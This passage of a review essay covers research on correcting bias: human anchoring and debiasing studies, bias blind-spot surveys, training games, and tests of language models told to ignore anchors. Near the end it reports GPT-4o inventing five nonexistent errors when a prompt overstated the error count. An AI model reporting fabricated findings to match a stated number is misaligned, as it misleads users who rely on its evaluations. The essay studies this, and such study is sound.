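Other replications had similar results. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2021 study by Kroworsch and colleagues that repeated a related 2006 experiment. That study also found evidence against the idea that warnings make people adjust more from their own anchors.

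So the kind of anchor probably does not explain why warnings fail. Whether effort matters is less clear. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* was a preregistered study in which experimenters supplied anchors to 1,968 participants. It found that anchoring was stronger when people had something else to keep in mind, which suggests that giving the question their full attention helps people resist the anchor somewhat. Incentives had little or no effect in the same study, so wanting to be accurate does not seem to be enough.

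### Which way to adjust

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offer a reason why incentives for accuracy fail to reduce anchoring. In their example, someone estimates the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering the figure 500,000. She might guess 520,000 without much conviction. If she then learns that an accurate answer will earn her money, she has no particular reason to go higher. She may worry that she was wrong to go up at all, and move back towards the anchor.

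Simmons and colleagues studied what people believe about their adjustments by asking 179 students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after considering 1,200 miles. The students then said whether their estimate was more likely to be too high or too low. Of those who did not know whether the true distance was above or below 1,200 miles, 27% thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 51% of those who had learned this. For a question about the population of Colorado, the figures were 31% and 48%.

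This helps explain why people do not move further from an anchor when they try harder. In the usual anchoring experiment, most people think they have already moved far enough or too far. But the students were asked about the true distance, not about what they would have said without the anchor. A student may think her answer is too far from 1,200 miles because she suspects the true distance is close to that number, without having any view about whether the number influenced her.

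In a larger experiment, 249 students answered ten questions, and some of them could win $100 for accuracy. The prize reduced the anchoring effect on all ten questions when the students knew which side of the anchor the answer was on, but had no consistent effect when they didn't. The average anchoring index was also lower when they knew the side, 0.32 rather than 0.51. Part of that difference comes from the information itself rather than from correcting for bias. Someone who learns that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles can rule out every lower answer, so her unbiased judgment changes along with her reported one. The *Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that information about direction had little or no effect by itself.

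The same pattern appeared with anchors that people supplied themselves. Simmons and colleagues asked some participants for the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human and others for the average temperature of a bobcat, expecting both groups to start from normal human temperature. People know that a record fever is above normal, but few know whether bobcats are warmer than humans. When offered a prize and a chance to revise, the first group moved further from the anchor, by 0.24 standard deviations on the researchers' measure, and the second moved back towards it by 0.21.

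A warning can give people a different reason to adjust in a particular direction. A student who has guessed 700 doctors after seeing a large ID number, and then learns that large numbers raise estimates, has a reason to lower her guess even if she has no idea how many doctors there are. This may be why the students in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who were warned after answering revised their answers downwards, although they didn't know how far to go.

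### Giving reasons against the anchor

If an anchor works by bringing a biased selection of facts to mind, people might do better to look for the missing facts than to adjust their estimate by a guess at the bias. The strategy of considering the opposite applies this idea by having people look for reasons why the anchor might be wrong.

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the effect of asking people for reasons against an anchor on 60 car mechanics and dealers in Germany. The experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks to some experts, and about 5,000 to others. He asked whether his figure was too high or too low, and then what the expert thought the car was worth. With half of the experts, he first said that a friend had called his figure too high (or too low), and asked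 for reasons against the figure.

| | After 2,800 marks | After 5,000 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the anchor | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

The anchor moved the experts' valuations by more than 1,000 marks even though they had the car in front of them. Asking them for reasons against the anchor price removed about two-thirds of that gap. Experts who gave more reasons against the high price tended to value the car lower, but this correlation was not quite significant and did not appear for the low price. Each group had only fifteen experts, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

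It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from giving reasons. The experts asked for reasons were also told that a friend thought the first figure was too high or too low. The friend's opinion may have counted as evidence about the car's value, and it may also have made it easier to contradict the customer. Mussweiler and colleagues considered the second possibility and pointed out that a customer who suggested a low figure would hardly be offended by a higher valuation, yet the request for reasons affected those valuations too.

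Their second study used anchors that supposedly came from a random device, so participants could contradict them without offending anyone. Thirty-one students estimated how likely Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely Oskar Lafontaine was to become a candidate, after considering an anchor of 20% for one question and 80% for the other. Some first listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none.

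On average, the arguments moved estimates by about half a standard deviation in either direction, compared with about a third for the anchors, which suggests that considering the opposite can overcorrect. Without arguments, estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. With arguments, the anchoring effect reversed: students who saw the high anchor and argued against the event gave estimates 0.38 standard deviations *lower* than students who saw the low anchor and argued for it. These groups had only about ten students each and the article does not test this comparison, so the reversal may be chance. One would still expect it, because the effect of three arguments depends on how persuasive they are, not on how far the anchor has moved the estimate.

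Mussweiler and colleagues argue that considering the opposite is easier than adjusting an answer by a theory of the bias, because people only need to know that there is a bias, not its direction or size. They concede that someone who looks for reasons against a number that has not influenced her may make an accurate judgment worse, which is another kind of unneeded correction. Still, the method is more promising than a warning alone. Debiasing reduced anchoring in the *Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, while the replications of Epley and Gilovich found no benefit from telling people about the effect and asking them to adjust.

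### Why people correct too little for anchors

People who corrected for a disliked speaker or for discredited evidence sometimes went too far, but with anchors, people usually correct too little or not at all. Wilson and colleagues think the difference lies in people's naive theories. Most people readily believe that disliking someone could make them unfair, but they cannot see how an ID number could affect their opinion about doctors. Because they believe the bias is tiny, they correct very little.

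This explanation fits the low ratings that students gave for the ID number's influence on them and the different responses to true and false warnings. It fits less well with the finding that students who reported more influence gave higher estimates (*r* = .26). If people correct according to their beliefs, those who think the anchor raised their estimate a great deal should subtract more and end up lower. Perhaps the anchor had affected these students more and they partly noticed, or they may have looked at their high answers afterwards and concluded that the number must have influenced them. Because the students gave the ratings last, we can't tell from the correlation what they believed when they made their estimates.

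The alternative is that people correct too little because the anchor has changed the evidence they have in mind. Someone who suspects that she dislikes a speaker can try to set the feeling aside and reconsider the arguments. But if the selective accessibility model is right, a person who reconsiders her estimate of a river's length because she suspects an anchor raised it will mostly think of facts that suggest a long river. The better results from giving opposing reasons support this view, though not decisively. The students who argued for or against Kohl's victory shifted their estimates even when their arguments agreed with the anchor, so new arguments may move people whatever caused the original bias.

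The two explanations are compatible. Biased evidence may be one reason people believe an anchor has hardly affected them, since their answer looks reasonable every time they check it. That belief would then determine how much they correct for the anchor.

The contrast with other experiments may be partly due to the size of the bias. A correction that is about right for a large bias can be far too much for a small one, as it apparently was for the careful readers in Petty and colleagues' study of the exam proposal. Researchers choose anchors that have a large effect, so a correction that would overshoot after a mild influence could leave most of an anchor's effect in place. Caution may also contribute, since a student who is unsure how far the ID number raised her estimate can have good reason to subtract less than her best guess of its effect.

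An experimenter could separate the effects of beliefs and evidence by telling people the size of the bias. Suppose one group hears that the ID number typically adds 300 doctors to an estimate, and another hears that it adds 1,000. If people undercorrect only because they think the bias is small, the first group should come close to the control group's average and the second should overcorrect. If both groups accept the figure but still subtract only a little, because a much lower answer looks wrong to them, the explanation must lie in the evidence they have in mind.

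## Surveys of beliefs about one's own bias, and training studies

If people correct by as much as they think they are biased, their corrections can be no more accurate than those beliefs. The students who saw an ID number before guessing how many doctors were in the phone book thought it had barely affected them, and their estimates stayed far too high. Psychologists have surveyed people's beliefs about many other biases, but they seldom ask how large people think their own bias is. They have also tried to train people to be less biased, which could work by improving those beliefs or in some other way.

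### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might just think they reason better than most of the country, so the researchers had another 30 students compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but remained, at 5.05 against 5.85.

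*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) summarises the usual explanation, which is that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. Suppose the teacher asks herself whether she marked down a pupil she dislikes. She remembers looking for good points in the essay and does not remember deciding to be harsh. She concludes that she was fair, although biased thinking seldom leaves a memory. Her colleague has no access to her thoughts and sees only that the pupils she dislikes get low marks, so he suspects bias. The explanation also relies on naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are. This belief leads the teacher to trust what she found when she searched her memory. If her colleague would have given the essay a higher mark, she may decide that he is biased.

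If this is right, people should have no blind spot for failings they can easily notice in themselves. The students in the second survey rated themselves as slightly *more* prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, though the difference could be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues then asked 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider range of biases. The travellers thought they were less susceptible than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but about equally susceptible to the more noticeable ones. However, most of the biases that were hard to notice were also more embarrassing. How badly a bias reflects on someone predicted the gap between the travellers' ratings of themselves and of others better (*r* = .70) than how easy the bias is to notice (*r* = −.42), so vanity may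 matter at least as much as introspection. A later review, *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, gives both as causes.

Most people did not think they had just shown the bias, even after reading a description of it. Ninety-one students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and predicted how they would score on an objective measure. Of the 79, 24% thought the measure would be less flattering than their own ratings, 63% thought they had been accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

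Some of them were probably right, because about half of any group is above its median. If 45 of the 91 students really were better than most, then about 34 of the 79 had flattered themselves, but only 19 said so. Any students who had flattered themselves but thought they had been too modest would have made their error worse by trying to correct it, because they would have raised their ratings further.

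The last study in the article compared how people judged a bias in themselves and in a partner when both had just shown it. Twenty pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one, regardless of their answers. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid, with an average of 4.53 on a seven-point scale against 2.13 for the partner. Students thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). Nearly all of this difference came from the students with high scores, who rated the influence at 3.67 for themselves and 5.00 for their partners. Students with low scores gave ratings of 3.40 and 3.60.

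These figures still don't show whether the students underestimated their bias. Like several of the correction experiments, the study had no neutral group, so the size of each student's bias is unknown. Even if it were known, it couldn't be compared with an influence of 3.57 out of 7, which isn't measured in points on the validity scale.

### Measuring the blind spot

Scopelliti and colleagues turned the survey into a test of how much individuals differ. People rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, from 1 to 7, and their score is the average American's rating minus their own. Across 661 people, the mean score was 1.48. About 85% scored clearly above zero across the items, and only one person scored clearly below it. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of .80 between two tests eight days apart. People still reported some bias of their own. In the first sample of 172,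 they rated themselves at about 4.0 on average, the middle of the scale, and the average American at about 5.4.

A high scorer might be correct that she is less biased than other people. To check, the researchers gave 100 people a set of decision-making tasks, such as one testing whether they ignored money already spent, and found no relation between their blind spot scores and how well they did. But most of these tasks did not measure the biases on the scale, and a sample of 100 could easily miss a weak relation.

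High scorers also took less advice. In another study, 178 people guessed the weights of 30 household objects, saw someone else's guess and could then revise their own. People with scores one standard deviation below the mean moved 22% of the way towards the other guess, while those one standard deviation above it moved 16%. The difference is small, but it is consistent with people giving less weight to others' opinions when they think others are more biased.

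The study most relevant to correction tested whether high scorers learn less from training. Its 297 participants read either a short article on an unrelated subject or one about the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their personality when the situation would have made almost anyone do the same. They then answered nine questions designed to elicit that error. The article about the error helped low scorers more than high scorers, and Scopelliti and colleagues suggest that the blind spot makes bias harder to reduce.

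The reported regression allows a less discouraging reading. It implies that without training, someone with a blind spot score of 0.5 made about 5.7 errors and someone with a score of 2.5 made about 4.2. With training, both made about 3.5. High scorers gained less because they had fewer errors to eliminate. On this test, people who believed they were less biased were right. They may still have resisted the training somewhat, since 3.5 errors out of nine left plenty of room for improvement.

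### The same decisions, attributed to an algorithm

People may see more bias in others than in themselves because the others really are more biased. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, avoided this problem by asking people about the same decisions presented in two ways. Participants made a series of ratings and later judged how much factors such as race had influenced them. In one version, described in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the researchers showed people their own ratings and falsely told them that an algorithm had produced them. People saw more bias in the ratings when they thought they were the algorithm's than when they knew they were their own. The ratings were identical, so at least one of the two judgments must have been wrong.

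The effect persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgment of someone else who had seen the same ratings. It also appeared among members of the disadvantaged group. Participants were about as good at seeing bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions as in other people's decisions, so their judgments of themselves seem to be the exception.

Participants were also more likely to correct the ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, and Callahan (2024) reports in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* that these corrections reduced the actual bias. By the algebra in the first section, the average correction must have been in the right direction and less than twice the size of the bias, though it could still have been larger than the bias.

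In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Carey Morewedge, one of the researchers, told Advanced Science News that algorithms could give people "a more realistic perspective on their degree of bias". The evidence for this is incomplete. The bonus rewarded people for agreeing with each other, not for being right about the size of the bias, and people who have heard that algorithms discriminate may see discrimination in any ratings labeled as an algorithm's. A test with unbiased ratings would help, because if people corrected those too, the label would be causing unneeded corrections.

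### Whether, which way and by how much

To correct a mark, a teacher who dislikes a pupil needs to know whether her dislike affected it, whether it raised or lowered it, and by how many marks. Surveys on the blind spot mostly ask about the first of these. People answer on a scale, but a 4 out of 7 for favouring attractive people could mean that someone does it often but slightly, or rarely but by a lot, so it wouldn't tell the teacher how many marks to take off. The Stanford students who judged whether they had flattered themselves were asked about direction but not amount.

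Few studies measure how large people believe a bias is in a way that can be compared with its actual size. Petty and Wegener came closer than the blind spot surveys in their work on naive theories, because they compared the strength of people's beliefs with the size of their corrections. That comparison shows whether people act on their beliefs, but not whether the beliefs are accurate.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) is one of the few studies to compare believed influence with measured influence. Participants worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one, then rated how much each had influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one (*d* = 0.57), although the biased algorithm had made them more biased by as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate. The ratings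 don't need to be converted into the units of the task, because equal influences should have received equal ratings. The comparison shows that participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's, but they could have overestimated both. Some may also have taken "influenced" to mean "persuaded", and a person can be persuaded by good advice without regarding the influence as a bias.

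A more direct measurement would not be hard. Comparing a teacher's marks for essays with and without names, as suggested earlier, would give *b*. Asking her how many marks she thinks her likes and dislikes added or removed would give *b*\*. If she then marked another batch while trying to correct for the bias, her marks would show whether she had subtracted the amount she named.

### Training by game and by video

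Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether one training session could reduce bias for months. In each of two experiments, people watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and suggested ways to avoid them, such as considering other explanations. The game also had players make decisions that tended to bring out the biases, showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems.

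The first experiment covered the blind spot, the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias (seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes). The second covered anchoring, projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). About 240 people completed the training in each experiment. About four-fifths of them took a follow-up test, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. The table gives the reduction in each bias as an effect size (*d*).

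| Bias | Game, same day | Game, follow-up | Video, same day | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These effects are large for a single session, but they are measured against people's own earlier scores. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. The researchers also appear to have divided the average change by the spread of individual changes, not the spread of scores, so the figures are not comparable with those from studies of trained and untrained groups. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because people were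 randomly assigned to one or the other.

That comparison also gives a clue to how the training works. Participants took a test of how well they could recognise the biases and tell them apart, scored from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the video raised the average score from 35 to 69 and the game raised it only from 36 to 59, yet the game reduced all three biases more. In the second experiment, the video again taught people more, but on the day of the training the game reduced two of the biases more and matched the video on anchoring. So the people who learned more about biases did not generally reduce their own biases more. However, the test did not cover how large participants' own biases were, and the game's personal feedback may have improved players' beliefs about that.

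Much of the training taught people to do something other than adjust their answers. In one problem, a cake made with honey and two other substitute ingredients has turned out well, and the player has to find out whether the honey was the reason. The game teaches players to bake the cake again with sugar and change nothing else. Someone who had only become more cautious or more aware of her biases would have no particular reason to choose that test. Players improved on problems like this and on kinds of confirmation bias that the game had not covered (*d* = 0.79 on the day and 0.65 at the follow-up). Warnings alone rarely reduce anchoring, but it fell too, perhaps because the training told people to consider other possible anchors.

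Results outside this project are less dramatic. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined 383 results from 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Their summary, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, describes the effects as modest even where the training worked, and recommends plenty of practice with immediate feedback.

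More training may produce more lasting effects. Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, studied students who spent a semester learning rules of good reasoning and then practising them in situations where people tend to misapply them. Compared with students in other philosophy classes, they showed less bias on four rules, with effect sizes above 0.80 that lasted up to 16 months. They did no better on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Students in different classes may have differed from the start, but the course is a clear example of teaching people a procedure and how to recognise when to use it.

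### An unannounced test

In all the laboratory experiments with the games and videos, people knew that someone was testing their judgment. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, looked for an effect when people didn't know they were being tested. Graduate business students at HEC Paris signed up to play the game from the first experiment. In one of their ordinary classes, they also had to solve a case about a motor-racing team. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the game, and because of the timetable, some students played before solving it and others after.

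The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. A racing team must either race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, but no clear pattern. A second graph shows the races without failures, and only students who compare the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. Most trained students still chose to race, but a drop of 13 percentage points is respectable for a training game they had played an average of 18 days earlier.

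The students chose their own sessions, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the training. The trained students did score higher on a short test of whether people think past an intuitive answer, though the game may have caused that. The training effect remained after the researchers controlled for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case, before or after. In this group, 50.0% of the trained students and 85.7% of the untrained students chose to race. Students who chose sessions so close together are unlikely to differ much, but the sample is small.

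In an article for PsyPost, *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers argue that the result answers the worry that training makes people overcorrect, because trained students were more likely to choose the best solution. But the best solution, withdrawing from the race, was also the cautious one, so a student whom the game had made wary of every confident plan would have chosen it too. Trained students were less confident in their answers, whichever they chose. They also gave fewer arguments for racing, which the researchers attribute to less one-sided reasoning, but general caution could have had the same effect.

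A second version of the case could separate the two explanations. Suppose half the students received graphs that, when compared, showed that the engine was safe in cold weather. If trained students raced more often than untrained ones in that version and less often in the original, the training would have taught them to read the evidence better. If they withdrew more often in both, it would have made them more cautious, and in the safe version they would miss a race they should have entered.

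Most of the outcome measures in the training studies have a similar limit. Morewedge and colleagues scored each bias from 0, for no biased answers, to 100. Someone who learns about the fundamental attribution error might afterwards refuse to infer anything about anyone's character, even from an article that the writer freely chose to publish. She would have overcorrected, but she would get a perfect score on a test that counts only how often people infer too much. A fall in such a score is good evidence that people make the original error less often, but almost no evidence about whether they now make the opposite one.

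The blind spot scale is an exception, because a person who rates herself as more biased than others gets a negative score. Sellier and colleagues gave it to 225 of the students after the case. The untrained students averaged 1.26 and the trained ones 0.85, so training removed about a third of the gap between how biased students rated others and themselves, and the average stayed above zero. The remaining gap is undercorrection if the students were as biased as the average American they compared themselves with. If they were a little less biased, some of it was accurate.

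## Tests of language models told to ignore an anchor

People usually correct too little after being warned about an anchor, perhaps because they believe it has hardly affected them. Researchers have given language models similar warnings. If a belief-based theory such as the flexible correction model also applied to language models, a warning would help only when the language model could identify what had influenced its answer and estimate by how much. Extra reasoning would not help by itself, because a language model can reason at length about a question without considering what else has influenced its answer.

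Similar behaviour in people and models does not show a shared mechanism. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The study measured how far an anchor moved the probabilities of the possible answers, and how much the part of the prompt containing the anchor contributed to those probabilities. The two measures did not always agree, and Valencia-Clavijo cautions that anchored answers do not imply that models share the mental processes behind human anchoring. A warning to ignore the anchor might even work by making the number count for less in the model's calculations, which would be more like covering up the anchor than estimating the bias and correcting for it.

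The same model can answer with and without the anchor, so most of these experiments have a blinded baseline, which many studies of people lack.

### A warning about earlier scores

Companies often use one language model to grade another's output. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier grade affects a later one. Eight models scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a "prior score". The researchers chose that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

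Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw a prior score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate also fell by 22 percentage points. The prior score was probably not the only cause. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also included a score. The prompt also did not say that the scores were random, and an examiner who learned that a colleague had rejected an essay might reasonably look harder for faults.

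The researchers then tried two instructions on GPT-4.1, using one summary and 500 calls per prompt version. The first was to give a step-by-step analysis before scoring, and the second was a warning to disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details.

| Instruction | Score without prior score | Score with prior score | Shift | Change per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
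| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard prior scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning did not reduce the total shift, and the step-by-step analysis increased it. The warning raised scores by about a quarter of a point even when there was no prior score to disregard, so the right baseline for the warned score of 4.04 is 4.50. Comparing it with the ordinary baseline of 4.25 would have wrongly suggested that the warning halved the shift.

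That rise may not be an unneeded correction for bias, even though nothing had lowered GPT-4.1's score. The request for step-by-step analysis, which doesn't mention bias, raised the baseline almost as much, so adding any instruction of this kind may change how GPT-4.1 marks.

The last column is in effect an anchoring index, and it fell from 0.27 to about zero with the warning. Scores were then about the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, but they were still almost half a point lower than with no prior score. Researchers who had tested high and low anchors without a control group would have missed this difference and concluded that the warning had worked completely.

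The warning worked better on real data. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes, from compliant to prohibited. For 219 messages, the prompt included a wrong label, presented as an earlier classifier's choice. This lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there, give or take about five points. An earlier classifier had actually mislabeled another 222 messages. Including its label in the prompt made GPT-4.1 more likely to repeat the mistake, by 15.8 percentage points without the warning and by 7.7 with it.

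A belief-based theory offers one explanation for the difference. To undo the effect of a prior score, a judge has to know how many points to add back, but a judge who distrusts a label can sort the message afresh without estimating anything. But the comparison involves only one model and two very different tasks. Also, every label GPT-4.1 saw was wrong, so a model that avoided whatever label it was shown would have done well too. Detecting overcorrection would require including correct labels to see whether the warning led GPT-4.1 to reject those as well.

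In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Prompts designed to reduce bias greatly weakened the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first. A model can stop favouring the first option without an estimate of how strong that tendency was. The same approach lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring.

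### Reasoning for longer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can ask for more or less of it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces bias, using 12,350 calls to seven models and 30 management decisions that covered anchoring and five other biases. Each decision came in a plain version and a version with an addition or rewording that should not affect the choice. The bias score is the difference between the answers to the two versions, as a fraction of the response scale. It is positive if the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

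Kraishan requested limits on reasoning of between 0 and 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and recorded how many tokens each model used. The limits often had little effect. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 tokens whenever reasoning was on, whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's reasoning version used more than 1,000 even when the requested limit was 0. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 both stayed within the limits and reasoned for longer as they rose, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest limit.

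All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.163. Reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031, but this could easily be chance (*p* = .157). No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. These results fit the prediction that reasoning alone does not reduce bias, though they cannot rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

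Some evidence does suggest that reasoning reduces anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, counted how many of about 100 questions showed a clear anchoring effect in each of eleven models. The two reasoning models showed it least often, on 22% of questions for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. The figure was 27% for GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, and 60% for one very small model. But the two reasoning models were also among the largest, so their size may explain the result. Kraishan avoided this problem for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 by testing each model with reasoning on and off.

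Huang, Bie and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce anchoring in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When the models were asked to think carefully and cautiously, the share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 35% to 37% for Llama and from 40% to 43% for Qwen. Giving them another turn to improve their answer did not help Llama and raised Qwen's share to 48%. The most promising method had the model set out a standard for its answer before answering. This lowered Llama's share to 25% but did not lower Qwen's. As with people, a specific procedure seems more useful than encouragement to be careful, although it helped only one of the two models here.

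Kraishan tested one other instruction, which asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect. With so few questions, the result falls just short of significance (*p* = .057). The instruction drew attention to the anchor without calling it a bias, much like the reminder that Strack and colleagues gave students about the tone task, although that reminder reversed the students' ratings.

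### When the anchor is the only number available

An anchor may be useful information, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily biased. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run, on real facts and on invented quantities that it could not have known. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the real facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. The usual figure for people is about 0.49.

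In half of the conditions, the prompt said that this was a study of anchoring bias. That did not reduce the effect, and on the invented quantities the index rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01 in the simplest version. Naming a bias may even lead a model to display it. In Bose's test, gpt-oss-120B never followed scripted characters who gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but it followed them 83% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. A warning that names a bias could backfire unless it also tells the model to avoid it.

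Bose accepts that repeating the anchor may be a rational use of the only information in the prompt. The reasoning is like that for the bicycle buyer who combines her valuation with the usual price. Suppose a judge's own estimate has an error variance of *s*², the number in the prompt has an error variance of *a*², and the two errors are independent and average zero. The most accurate estimate gives the number in the prompt a weight of

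*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²).

The number should have no influence on a judge who knows the answer, because *s*² is zero, while a judge who has no idea should nearly copy it, because *s*² is very large. Bose's two results could therefore both come from a judge who follows this rule perfectly. A judge with partial knowledge should be partly influenced, so a better test would use questions whose answers the model partly knows.

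The formula also implies that copying a random number, such as one from a wheel of fortune, is a mistake. The number carries no information about the answer, so it should get no weight, however little the judge knows. A fair test of anchoring therefore has to give the model the source of the number.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested some of the newest models in this research. For each of 50 factual questions, the anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and others to a reliable reference source. When the prompt described the anchor as random, gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices, and gpt-oss-120B had an index of 0.04. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, which means it nearly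 copied the supposedly random numbers, a bias by any reasonable definition.

The newer models may have low figures because they could already answer the questions, not because they were less affected by the anchors. In preliminary tests, gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one. This reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B, whose index fell to 0.34, but increased it in gpt-oss-120B, whose index rose to 0.20.

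Resistance to an anchor may depend more on confidence than on being right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models could resist anchors when they were confident and wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. In the formula, resistance depends on how large the judge takes *s*² to be. A model that ignores an anchor may just be confident, without having corrected for any bias.

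A number can also be part of an instruction. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 passages, each with three to seven language errors. The prompts overstated or understated the number of errors in a passage by two. When the prompt gave the higher number instead of the lower one, the counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 82–94% of the difference between the two numbers. The counts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, but they were too low with every prompt.

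Without a hint, GPT-4o found only one of the four errors in one passage. When told there were six, it reported the same one and five that did not exist. Yang points out that the experiment cannot separate anchoring from following instructions. A user who states a count as fact presumably wants the model to take it seriously, so the shift is not clearly a bias in the sense used here, though inventing errors is plainly a fault.

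### Answers that fall on the other side

Most of these results show too little correction or none. The closest result to measured overcorrection comes from Jhang's hindsight experiment, which used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one call, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, it was told that the outcome had happened, then asked to set this aside and predict "from the situation alone".

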